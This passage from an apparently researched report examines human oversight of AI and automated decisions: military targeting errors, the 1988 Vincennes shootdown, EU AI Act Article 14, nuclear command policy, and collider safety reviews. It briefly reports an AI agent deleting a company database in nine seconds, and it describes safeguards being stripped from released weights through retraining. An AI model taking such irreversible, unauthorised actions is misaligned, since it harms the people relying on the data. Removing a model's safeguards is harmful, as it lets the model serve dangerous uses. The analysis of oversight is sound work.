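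Analysts can also use AI to write up a claim in the format of a standard intelligence report. According to the account, the report was "prepared with the help of" AI, which may or may not have included the writing. Using AI to write it would add no evidence but could make the claim more convincing, since readers usually take the standard format as a sign that a trained person has weighed the sources. An auditor should therefore ask which sentences AI wrote and what the analyst checked before sending them on. The report should name the original source of the claim and mark any identification that came from a chatbot.

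The people who conducted the last review had the information and power they needed, and evidently enough time. It is less clear whether the military can count on such a review again. That depends on whether officers always return to the original evidence before boarding a foreign ship, or whether somebody just happened to become suspicious that day. An investigation could find out by asking what prompted the review and how many earlier operations had received one.

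### The Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The airliner had taken off from Bandar Abbas in Iran for Dubai about seven minutes earlier. The crew of the Vincennes, who were fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, mistook it for an F-14 fighter coming to attack them.

The ship carried Aegis, a computerised combat system that tracked aircraft by radar and recorded what it measured. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the navy's investigation, compared those recordings with the crew's testimony. Crew members reading the system had reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship and gaining speed. The recordings showed that it was in fact climbing steadily, and was at about 12,000 feet when the captain, Will Rogers, decided to fire.

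The mistake began with a transponder signal, the coded reply that an aircraft sends to a radar signal. The airliner was sending a civilian code, but an operator on the Vincennes also reported a military code that the navy associated with Iranian F-14s. Fogarty's team thought the operator had probably picked up this code from another aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, a military as well as civilian airfield, because he had left his equipment set to that distance.

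Several other checks failed in the next few minutes. A crew member looked for the flight in the airline schedules and missed it; the airliner had left 27 minutes late. The ship broadcast warnings, but most went out on a military frequency the airliner could not receive, and those on the civilian distress frequency did not identify the airliner in a way its pilots would easily have recognised. One officer told Rogers that the aircraft might be commercial. Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge this, while others went on reporting an F-14.

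Rogers also told his superior, an admiral on another ship, that he meant to fire if the aircraft kept coming. The admiral agreed, on condition that Rogers warn the aircraft first. The admiral could have forbidden the shot, but he was relying on the Vincennes crew's description of the aircraft, so his approval added no evidence that the description was correct.

The best independent check was the frigate USS Sides, which was also tracking the aircraft. Its captain, David Carlson, had correctly concluded that it was no threat. He did not object over the radio before Rogers fired, and later explained that he had assumed the Vincennes crew, with their more advanced system, knew something he did not. If nearby ships had been required to report any disagreement at once, Rogers would have heard Carlson's doubts.

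Rogers had about three minutes and forty seconds between learning that the aircraft might be a threat and deciding to fire. He used some of that time well, holding his fire after the aircraft came within the range at which he had said he would shoot. The delay did not help because the reports he received while he waited were wrong.

How sure Rogers needed to be before firing depends on what he thought an attack would do. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft had hit another American ship in the Gulf, the USS Stark, with two missiles and killed 37 sailors. Counting only lives, if Rogers expected a similar loss and knew that an airliner might carry 290 people, he needed to be about 89 per cent sure that he was under attack, or 290 / (290 + 37). If he expected to lose his ship and all of the roughly 400 people on board, he needed to be about 42 per cent sure. The Stark's captain had failed to defend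 his ship, which must have made holding fire look more dangerous to Rogers than it would have a few years earlier.

Fogarty attributed the false reports largely to stress and to the crew's unconscious tendency to fit the data to what they expected. Iran has never accepted that the shooting was an innocent mistake. The recordings make it hard to blame the radar, but they cannot show what anyone intended.

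The design of the equipment was also partly to blame. The large screens in front of Rogers did not show altitude. In the middle of a gun battle, crew members had to read the altitude as a number on a small display and work out for themselves whether the aircraft was climbing or descending. Aegis had also changed the airliner's track number, the label that the crew used for it. One later explanation is that somebody asked about the old number, which by then belonged to an American aircraft descending a long way off, and received correct information about that aircraft instead of the airliner. Fogarty's investigation recommended improving the displays.

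### Did AI cause, hasten or fail to prevent the error?

| Check | Minab school, 2026 | Chinese ship, 2026 | Iran Air 655, 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First identification | The database kept an old classification | A chatbot reportedly misidentified the cargo | The operator linked a stray military signal to the airliner |
| Contrary evidence | A note stayed in another system; commanders reportedly overrode warnings | Did not stop the first report | The crew reported a descent while the system showed a climb |
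| Independent review | The civilian-protection team did not see the site | Officials found the mistake late | The Sides had doubts but did not object |
| Time | Planners shortened it | Long enough for a review | Under four minutes |
| Final authority | Approved the strike | Called off the boarding | Fired |

AI caused an error if the false claim would not have existed without AI. It hastened the error if the claim already existed, but AI sped up the work so much that people skipped or rushed a check that would have caught the claim. It merely failed to prevent the error if people would have made the same decision at the same speed without AI.

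For Minab, the evidence so far rules out only the simplest version of the first possibility, because the false classification predated the campaign. AI might still have caused the strike by moving the site up the target list. To test that, investigators would need Maven's logs, and could compare its recommendations with any target list staff drew up without it. They could also rerun the software on the same records with the school correctly labelled.

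To find out whether AI hastened the strike, investigators would need to know when each person opened and approved the file, and the same times for similar targets in earlier campaigns. If analysts used to spend an hour checking recent images and now skipped this because they trusted Maven to do it, the software and their trust in it had together removed a check. If commanders had demanded 1,000 targets in a day and cut the reviewers regardless of the software, people might have rushed just as much with older tools. Interviews could help separate these explanations, and according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, investigators have questioned service members who took part. But people who approved a disastrous strike have a reason to say they trusted the software, so investigators should give more weight to messages and training materials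 from before 28 February.

In the ship case, the most useful evidence would be the analyst's question, the chatbot's answer and the material the chatbot was given. If that material plainly described something harmless, the chatbot caused the error. If it was ambiguous, several analysts who have not heard about the incident should examine it without AI. If most of them also see nuclear components, the chatbot made a mistake that people would probably have made anyway.

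The Vincennes had no AI in the modern sense, so its case is about automation in general. The recordings show that the system did not produce the false report of a descent. Crews could repeat the encounter in a simulator, some with the old displays and some with screens that show whether an aircraft is climbing. If the second group made far fewer mistakes, the design of the display contributed to the error. A program that compared the crew's spoken reports with the radar might also have detected the contradiction, provided that it could get Rogers's attention within those few minutes.

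## Testing a process against legal and official requirements for human oversight

Many laws and official policies now require a person to oversee an AI system or to make the final decision. An organisation can often appear to comply by appointing someone who approves whatever the system recommends. Anyone judging a process therefore needs to know what the rules require and to check separately whether the oversight prevents errors.

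### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, a category that includes some uses in hiring, law enforcement and health care, as In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* explains. Suppliers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
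- stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name
- interpret the system's output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a safe halt.

The oversight should match the system's risks, autonomy and setting. Another article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

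These powers are not enough when an act is irreversible. Nobody can reverse a recommendation once someone has carried it out, and a stop button would not have saved the PocketOS database, which an AI agent deleted in nine seconds. The designer has to make the process hold the output until the overseer has had time to examine it.

The reference to automation bias is sensible but weak, because the supplier has to help overseers stay aware of the problem, and awareness gives only limited protection. In the Pakistani trial described earlier, all the doctors had taken a course on judging AI output critically, but planted errors still lowered their scores.

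Article 14 adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as picking someone out of a crowd by their face. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. Suppose a system scans 50,000 faces for one suspect and wrongly matches 0.1 per cent of them, or 50 people. If a checker wrongly confirms a tenth of false matches, one checker leaves an average of five innocent people under suspicion, and two independent checkers leave 0.5. But the program picks out faces that resemble the suspect's, so both checkers may wrongly confirm the same ones. The second checker should at least not know the first's answer, and would ideally have other evidence, such as where the person was that day.

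The two-person rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law considers it disproportionate. Police and border agencies are likely to be the main users of these systems, so the exception could remove much of the protection. The Act also excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so Article 14 does not apply to missile warning.

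The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. Duties for listed uses such as hiring and policing now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into products that already need safety approval follow in August 2028. Until the relevant date, an organisation can use Article 14 as a checklist but has no legal duty to follow it.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

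The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which the department reissued in 2023. It requires weapons to be designed so that the people in charge of them can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. The directive does not define "appropriate". In a 2018 paper for UN talks, the US government explained that no single level suits every weapon and situation, and that human judgement does not require manual control. A commander might exercise judgement by deciding where, when and why to use a weapon that then selects its own targets.

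The directive therefore allows autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human intervention once activated. It requires realistic testing, and senior officials must review most such weapons before development begins and again before anyone uses them. Some defensive weapons are exempt from review, and the deputy secretary of defence can waive the reviews for urgent military need. These rules should stop some badly tested weapons, but they set no minimum time for considering a target and no limit on how many attacks one person may supervise.

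Software that recommends targets for people to approve appears to fall outside the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon. If so, the directive did not require anyone to test whether officers using such software would notice an outdated record like the one behind the Minab strike.

In June 2026 President Trump ordered an update to the directive to account for AI's growing abilities, according to AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). The department does not appear to have published it, so the 2023 text probably still applies. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, points out that people still disagree about what counts as an autonomous weapon.

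The Pentagon has already changed its separate doctrine on choosing targets. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* describes a revision, approved in April 2026, in which the Pentagon anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. Both may be true, since the official was describing present practice and the revision concerns future systems. As noted earlier, though, monitoring gives the least protection against an irreversible act.

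International rules are unlikely to settle the matter soon. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that UN talks on autonomous weapons in November 2026 left open whether any future measures would be legally binding, after opposition from the United States and Russia.

### Promises about nuclear weapons

Governments have made more specific promises about nuclear weapons, but these differ in what they cover.

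| Commitment | Made by | What it covers | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | United States | Actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's decision | National policy, which a later president can change |
| Statement of November 2024 | United States and China | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Political statement without verification |
| Defence act for 2025 | US Congress | Human action in carrying out the president's decision | Statement of policy in law |
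| Resolution 80/23, December 2025 | UN General Assembly | Nuclear command systems | Recommendation |
| Shenzhen declaration, November 2026 | United States, China and Russia | Talks on nuclear risks, with no reported mention of AI | Political statement without a timetable |

American policy in 2022 was to keep a human "in the loop" for actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions. Britain and France adopted versions of it later that year, according to ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, an interview with two former US officials. The 2024 statement by Joe Biden and Xi Jinping is narrower, affirming "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". One of the officials, Pranay Vaddi, would not call it an agreement, because each country had put the same sentence in its own account of a meeting. But he considered it a success, given how rarely China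 will discuss nuclear policy.

Two members of Congress, Ed Markey and Ted Lieu, have proposed a law closer to the broader American policy. The John Quincy Adams Society (2025) describes their bill as requiring human oversight of every process that informs or carries out a launch. Congress does not appear to have passed it. The defence act for 2025 contains a weaker statement, that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action in carrying out the president's decisions.

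The UN resolution calls for human control over nuclear command systems. Pravda.Ru's *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI at APEC* reports that no nuclear-armed state supported it, because they thought its vague wording might restrict military development. The article also says the resolution prohibits AI from starting a strike, which is misleading because General Assembly resolutions on such matters do not bind states. In December 2026, 75 states made a similar appeal at a review conference of the treaty banning nuclear weapons. The nuclear-armed states did not attend, according to ETV Bharat's *అణ్వాయుధాలు ఏఐ నియంత్రణలో వద్దు* (2026).

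Some of those governments still accept the narrow principle. India told a UN committee in October that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, as News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026) reports. China's account of the September meeting between Xi and Trump affirmed that humans must keep AI under control, while the American account described a new dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) notes that these arrangements include no enforcement or verification.

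Hopes for something firmer rose before Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen in November. Their declaration repeated that nobody should ever fight a nuclear war and promised talks on reducing nuclear risks. But Renshaw and Hunnicutt found no arms-control commitments in it (*Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026).

### What a human decision leaves open

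A president can make the final decision and still depend on AI for the warning, the assessment of the enemy's intentions and the list of possible responses. The 2024 statement would allow all of this. Chris McGuire, the other official in the ChinaTalk interview, thinks AI should be used throughout nuclear command and communications, especially for early warning, as long as the president decides.

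Attacks are so rare that most reports of one can be false even when the program is very accurate, as in the earlier sensor example. A president who launched on a false report would still have kept the promise of human control.

"Human in the loop" used to mean more than this. The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* explains that people in nuclear command systems also checked and analysed incoming information and dealt with technical faults. During the American false alarms of 1979 and 1980, officers compared the displays with the sensors, which they could not have done if they had seen only a program's conclusion.

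The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* quotes Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first head of the Pentagon's AI centre, warning that AI could give leaders false confidence by combining separate sources into one coherent picture. The options presented to leaders can also mislead them. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* warns that commanders under pressure may have to choose from a menu written by an algorithm. If the menu lists three kinds of attack but omits waiting for the radars, the commander has only limited freedom to choose. Any such menu should include waiting, with an estimate of what the next few minutes would reveal.

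Some writers think the danger is exaggerated. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that militaries are adopting AI quickly but not for nuclear decisions, partly because authoritarian leaders do not want to give up power. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, also think nuclear uses of AI are a low priority at the Pentagon for now, although work continues on protecting command systems from hackers. This is good evidence that an automatic launch system is not imminent, but it is less reassuring about warnings and advice, because AI can influence a president through ordinary intelligence analysis without being connected to a nuclear system.

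The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* raises a related concern about AI that predicts an enemy's missile launch. A government might use such a prediction to justify attacking the missiles first with conventional weapons, and a promise about the decision to use nuclear weapons would not cover that attack. The article's evidence is indirect, drawn from contracts and official statements, so this use of AI is plausible but not established.

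### Making human control testable

The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that agreements between states must turn the broad principle of human control into operational safeguards. Pravda.Ru lists some technical ones, including keeping launch systems off networks that run AI and sending intelligence to command centres through one-way links. These would make it harder for software to start a launch by itself, but they would not help a president who receives a false warning through the one-way link.

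Another proposal, in War on the Rocks, is to set a maximum acceptable probability of accidental launch, whether the mistake came from a person, a program or both. But nobody could confirm from experience that a system met the limit, since confirming a limit of one in 10,000 a year would take about 30,000 years without an accident. A government would have to estimate the probability from tests of the components and assumptions about how they fail together, and those assumptions are the weakest part of such estimates. Making the estimate might still be useful, because the analysts would have to list every route to a mistaken launch.

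Fail-safe reviews are more practical. *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, from the American non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, describes them as comprehensive, independent and periodic examinations of how nuclear and related systems might lead to accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The United States carried out one in the early 1990s, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative wants every nuclear-armed state to conduct new ones that cover AI. Earlier reviewers could assume that systems would mostly behave as designed, that testers could validate them, and that human judgement would remain central. The organisation thinks these assumptions may no longer hold.

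*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Lin, 2025) recommends assessing AI's risks in the context of a country's wider nuclear posture. The same warning program is more dangerous in a country that plans to launch before enemy missiles arrive than in one that would wait and retaliate with surviving submarines.

A review could test human control by giving officers false AI assessments during an exercise. The officers would have as much time as they would in a real event, along with sensor data that the AI has not processed, and the review would measure how often they reject the false assessments. The reviewers could then repeat the exercise without the AI. If officers reject far fewer false warnings with the AI than without it, the AI has weakened their control, even if they still make every decision.

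Such reviews would be secret, so other countries could not tell whether they were done honestly. But a country benefits from finding faults in its own warning system whether or not its rivals do the same, so it does not need to wait for a treaty.

### Two objections to requiring an overseer

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies. He argued that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require, and that the policies make matters worse by legitimising flawed systems. A government agency can answer complaints about an unreliable program by pointing out that an official makes the final decision, and keep using the program without having to fix it or show that the official catches its mistakes.

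In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that the overseer also takes the blame when a system fails. Just as a car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the nearest human operator takes the blame and so protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant. Many people blamed the operators for not realising that a valve was stuck open, but the light on their control panel showed only that the system had sent a signal to close the valve, not whether it had closed.

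Sometimes the operator deserves part of the blame. In 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while the safety driver was streaming a television programme on her phone. She later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Prosecutors had already decided that Uber was not criminally liable. The official investigators faulted her inattention, but also criticised Uber for doing too little to keep drivers from becoming complacent. A company that has someone watch a mostly reliable machine for hours must plan for lapses in attention.

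Green's claim that people cannot do the job is too general. In-Mind cites some promising examples, including a study of an American child-welfare hotline by Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova (2020). A technical fault had given some families the wrong risk scores, and staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong. They had other information about the families, which probably helped. Green's argument about legitimacy is harder to answer, because In-Mind also reports strong evidence that people are more willing to accept AI when a human is involved, and this may be true even if the human improves nothing.

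One defence of human oversight is that it makes somebody accountable. A named official can explain a decision and face consequences for carelessness, which a program cannot. But holding her accountable is fair only if she could have prevented the harm. Gaube and colleagues warn against arrangements that give people responsibility without the agency to act on it. An organisation should therefore record who chose the system, who set the workload and who decided what the reviewer would see, so that these people are accountable too.

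Oversight can also give people a way to contest a decision. The person affected may have relevant information that is missing from the file, and a human reviewer can listen to it. In-Mind points out that this is of little use if the reviewer has no power to change the outcome. If the decision is irreversible, the person also has to receive notice and a hearing before anyone carries it out.

The best reply is to demand evidence that the oversight works, as Green himself largely proposes. He would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, provide evidence that its planned oversight is effective, and submit both to public review before adopting the system. Gaube and colleagues similarly judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee a system "effectively", so regulators could ask for such evidence, but it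 does not require a supplier to show what share of errors overseers catch.

### Telling oversight from a signature

The time spent on each case is easy to check. A reviewer who decides 240 cases in an eight-hour day averages two minutes per case. If a competent person needs ten minutes to read a file, the reviewer cannot have read more than a fifth of the files. The system's logs can also show whether she opened the evidence before approving.

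The share of recommendations that reviewers change is informative but easy to misread. Suppose an AI is wrong in 2 per cent of cases and reviewers are supposed to catch half of the errors. In 1,000 cases they should change about ten recommendations, and the chance that they would change none is about 0.004 per cent. If they changed none, either the AI makes far fewer errors than people think or the reviewers catch far fewer than they should.

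A high share does not prove that oversight works either. In-Mind gives the example of a medical program that is right in 90 per cent of cases, compared with 80 per cent for doctors. Suppose a doctor reviews 100 of its treatment plans, corrects four of the ten bad ones and spoils five of the 90 good ones. She has changed nine plans, but the number of bad plans has risen from 10 to 11. Her work might still be worthwhile if the four errors she corrected would have killed patients and the five she introduced only delayed treatment. An organisation therefore has to follow up the changes and count the errors reviewers correct separately from those they introduce.

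An organisation can use planted errors, described earlier, to measure how many errors reviewers catch. If reviewers catch all of 30 planted errors, the organisation can be 95 per cent confident that they miss fewer than about one in ten errors of that kind. It should set the pass mark before the test and give reviewers the same workload and time limits they have in real work.

Reviewers' authority is harder to measure. In 2020, England's exam regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm that gave about 40 per cent of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The EDPS, the EU's data protection supervisor, notes that Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator used the algorithm. To test whether reviewers have real authority, an auditor should ask when a reviewer last stopped a decision, how long this took, who could overrule the reviewer and what happened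 to the reviewer afterwards. If no reviewer has ever stopped a decision, the organisation can run a drill in which one tries to halt a harmless test action.

The EDPS also warns that reviewers may be afraid to override a system in case its recommendation turns out to be right. An auditor can compare how managers treated people who wrongly stopped an act with how they treated people who wrongly approved one. If only the first group had to explain themselves, reviewers have a reason to approve an act rather than stop it.

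If a process fails these tests, the organisation should treat its decisions as automated and ask whether it would let the AI carry out the irreversible act alone. If not, it should suspend the process until a reviewer has the time, evidence and authority to stop a mistake.

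## Deciding when there is no precedent and everyone bears the risk

Most ways of testing a decision process depend on experience with similar cases. An auditor can plant errors, for example, or count how many mistakes a reviewer caught. Such tests don't work for an act that nobody has tried before and that might kill everyone if it went wrong. Physicists faced this problem with the atomic bomb and again with particle colliders. Both times they had to rely on calculations, and most of the people who checked the calculations belonged to the same field as those who wanted to go ahead.

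### Whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere

At a meeting in Berkeley in 1942, the physicist Edward Teller warned that an atomic explosion might heat the air enough to make nitrogen nuclei fuse. If fusion released energy faster than the hot air lost it, the reaction could spread through the whole atmosphere. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) describes how Robert Oppenheimer took the problem to Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago laboratory developing reactors to make plutonium. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes Compton as preferring slavery under the Nazis to any chance of ending humanity. Oppenheimer and Compton concluded that they needed experiments to rule out the danger.

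Nobody did those experiments before the first atomic bomb test in July 1945. Hans Bethe, who led the theory division at the Los Alamos bomb laboratory, estimated that a chain reaction was very unlikely, but no one had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse.

The best-known calculation is a classified report that Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin wrote in 1946, after the test, so it may not match the reasoning people relied on in 1945. They compared the energy that fusion would produce with the energy that would escape as X-rays. Where they lacked data, they chose assumptions that exaggerated the danger. The energy lost still exceeded the energy produced at every temperature, though the margin shrank as the temperature rose. They concluded that further work was "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and had little experimental support.

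In the early 1950s, physicists at Oak Ridge, another government laboratory, measured the reactions and found fusion less likely than Teller's group had assumed. For security reasons, nobody told the experimenters directly why the data mattered, so they had little reason to hope for a reassuring answer. That made them a more independent check than Bethe, Teller or Compton, who were all working on the bomb.

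The wartime physicists were right, but Los Alamos made a serious mistake in a later calculation. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) gives the example of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test in 1954. The bomb's designers expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons but got 15, because they had neglected the contribution of one form of lithium. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

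### The collider reviews

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes atomic nuclei together. According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), the main controversy began when the physicist Frank Wilczek dismissed fears that the collider would create a black hole, but mentioned that it might produce "strangelets", clumps of a hypothetical form of matter. Under certain assumptions, a strangelet could convert the whole Earth into more of the same matter. Wilczek called such a disaster "not plausible", but reporters kept asking about it.

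The laboratory had four physicists review the danger: Wit Busza, Robert Jaffe and Wilczek from MIT, and Jack Sandweiss from Yale. They worked at universities but belonged to the same scientific community as the collider's users, and Wilczek had already stated his conclusion in public. Their *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* concluded that the proposed catastrophes were "firmly excluded" and that there was no reason for delay. But *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) notes that advances in string theory later undermined Wilczek's assumptions about why colliders could not make black holes.

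The reviewers also had evidence from the Moon, which has survived billions of years of being hit by cosmic rays, fast particles from space that often have more energy than any collider can produce. One weakness of this evidence is that debris from a cosmic ray hitting the Moon moves fast and might pass straight through, while two beams meeting head-on can leave slow debris behind. In *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, a second group of physicists therefore considered cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. Stars would eventually absorb any slow strangelets from those collisions, and dangerous ones would make stars explode more often than astronomers observe. The group calculated a risk below two in a billion for each year of operation. For a population of 6.5 billion, a risk at that limit would equal 13 expected deaths a year.

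Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, described ways these limits might fail, though he said these problems did not affect the theoretical reasons for thinking dangerous strangelets do not exist. He also noticed that in a later version of their report, the four reviewers no longer tried to decide how much risk was acceptable. That was an improvement, because physicists can estimate a risk but have no special authority to accept it for everyone else.

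In 2005 Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a further flaw in the argument, which is that people can observe only a world that survived. The same flaw affects the record of nuclear false alarms. Their corrected estimate was below one in a trillion a year, lower than the original limit, but by then RHIC had been running for five years on the basis of a flawed argument.

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) in Geneva had a stronger safety argument than RHIC's because each step could cover a failure of the one before. As Ord and colleagues explain, Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano first argued that any tiny black hole would evaporate. If that was wrong, a stable black hole would probably keep an electric charge, in which case those made by cosmic rays would already have stopped inside the Earth and done their damage. If that was wrong too, either black holes made by cosmic rays would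 have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see, or black holes would grow too slowly to threaten the Earth. The official *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008) found "no basis for any concerns". Mangano worked at CERN, the laboratory that built the collider, so the argument was no more independent than RHIC's.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), physicists never published odds for a black-hole disaster at the LHC, but Mangano once mentioned a figure below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk. Nobody can be that sure of an argument. Ord and colleagues point out that a safety report gives only the probability of catastrophe if its reasoning is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the total risk is

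P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion, but there is a one in 1,000 chance that the report has a serious flaw, and the risk if it does is also one in 1,000. The possibility of a flaw then contributes one in a million to the total risk, and the possibility that the report is sound adds only about one in a billion. The total is about 1,000 times the report's figure.

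A one in 1,000 chance of a flaw is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if all were scrutinised as closely as those in the leading journals. Physics may be more reliable, but the RHIC calculation had about 30 steps. Even if each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error was about three in 1,000.

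The obvious objection is that somebody has to invent the last number, the risk if the argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues admit that we have "very little idea" of it. Yet it almost entirely determines the answer, as these totals show for the same report and the same one in 1,000 chance of a flaw:

| Risk if the argument is flawed | Total risk |
|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | About 1 in a billion |
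| 1 in a million | About 2 in a billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in a million |
| 1 in 10 | About 1 in 10,000 |

A flawed argument can also have a true conclusion. When Tegmark and Bostrom corrected the RHIC argument, the estimated risk went down. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies that people who manage risks often have to work with rough expert judgements, because doing nothing is also a choice. That is a good reason to make an estimate, but the estimate may still be inaccurate.

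The formula is more useful for showing what someone must believe to call a risk acceptable. Ord and colleagues suppose that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from running the LHC. With 6.5 billion people at risk, the chance of catastrophe must then stay below about one in 6.5 million. If the chance that the safety argument is flawed is one in 10,000, the chance of catastrophe given a flaw must be below about 0.15 per cent. A reviewer can ask for reasons to believe that, and Ord and colleagues thought the LHC's safety report had not given enough.

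Critics also worry that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that there is no known way for a pencil to do that, so not dropping it seems just as likely to cause the disaster. This resolves the pencil case but doesn't settle how plausible a mechanism for disaster must be before an action needs review.

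A second, independent argument helps far more than extra confidence in the first. In the example above, if each of two arguments has a one in 1,000 chance of a flaw and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. The total risk then falls from one in a million to about two in a billion. But if a shared assumption has a one in 10,000 chance of invalidating both arguments, the total risk is about one in ten million. Ord and colleagues therefore recommend that different people repeat the calculations, and that one team try to show the act is dangerous while another makes an objective assessment.

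### When any one of several actors can go ahead

Only one laboratory could start RHIC, but with many dangerous acts, any of several people or organisations could act alone, so the most optimistic of them decides for everyone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) show in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that this makes harmful acts too common even when everyone involved wants only the common good.

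Suppose ten laboratories can each release something dangerous, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe and releasing it. The chance that all ten hold back is 0.95 to the power of ten, or 60 per cent, so the chance of a release is 40 per cent. With fifty laboratories, the chance of a release is 92 per cent. Armstrong (2016) begins *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* with the similar "winner's curse" at auctions, where the winner may be the bidder who most overestimated the item's value.

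The risk is lower if the laboratories make the same mistakes. If all ten relied entirely on one faulty test, they would all be right or all be wrong, and the chance of a release would be 5 per cent. When reviewers must all agree, shared mistakes raise the risk instead.

An entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, lists three remedies: deciding by a group procedure, talking with the others before acting, and following a norm of deferring to them. In the example, a majority vote would wrongly approve the release about three times in a million. If the laboratories kept deciding separately, each would have to cut its error rate from 5 to about 0.5 per cent to bring the combined risk down to 5 per cent.

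An individual can also correct for the curse by asking why nobody else has acted. Suppose a release is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and a laboratory recognises a safe one 80 per cent of the time but wrongly clears a dangerous one 5 per cent of the time. If its own review finds the release safe, the chance that it is safe is 94 per cent. If the laboratory then learns that three equally good laboratories independently judged the release dangerous, that chance falls to 13 per cent. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues for this reason that the curse is not a problem for rational agents as such. But real laboratories may not know what the others concluded, and the others' inaction is not evidence of danger if they never considered the release.

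Deference can also stop the one party that is right from acting. Suppose a release is beneficial but looks so dangerous that each of ten laboratories has only a 10 per cent chance of recognising its value. If any of them can act alone, the chance of release is 65 per cent. Under majority rule, it is about one in 7,000. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* defends independent action and notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support their principle.

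The objection is strong for ideas and reversible experiments, where one eccentric can be proved right and a mistake does limited damage, but much weaker for an act that could harm everyone permanently. The group can still let a lone optimist publish her reasons, ask for another vote and look for new evidence. This is difficult when the information itself is dangerous, because explaining the disagreement may release it.

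### Publishing a model's weights

AI developers who can publish the weights of a dangerous model are in almost the same position as the ten laboratories. If one company publishes, the other nine cannot undo the release by keeping their own models private, though their restraint may still give people time to prepare defences.

The harm from releasing a model also depends on what is already available. If someone has published an equally capable model, releasing another adds little danger, so the first release at a new level of capability deserves the most scrutiny. A developer who waits for others to publish first should not treat the others' decision as evidence that publishing was safe.

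OpenAI, for example, looked for relevant evidence before it published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025. Anyone with a model's weights can retrain it and remove its safeguards, so testing the model as published is not enough. OpenAI therefore trained versions of the models to be as capable as possible in dangerous areas of biology and cybersecurity, and judged that even these fell short of its threshold for high risk. Outside experts reviewed the method, but OpenAI made the decision.

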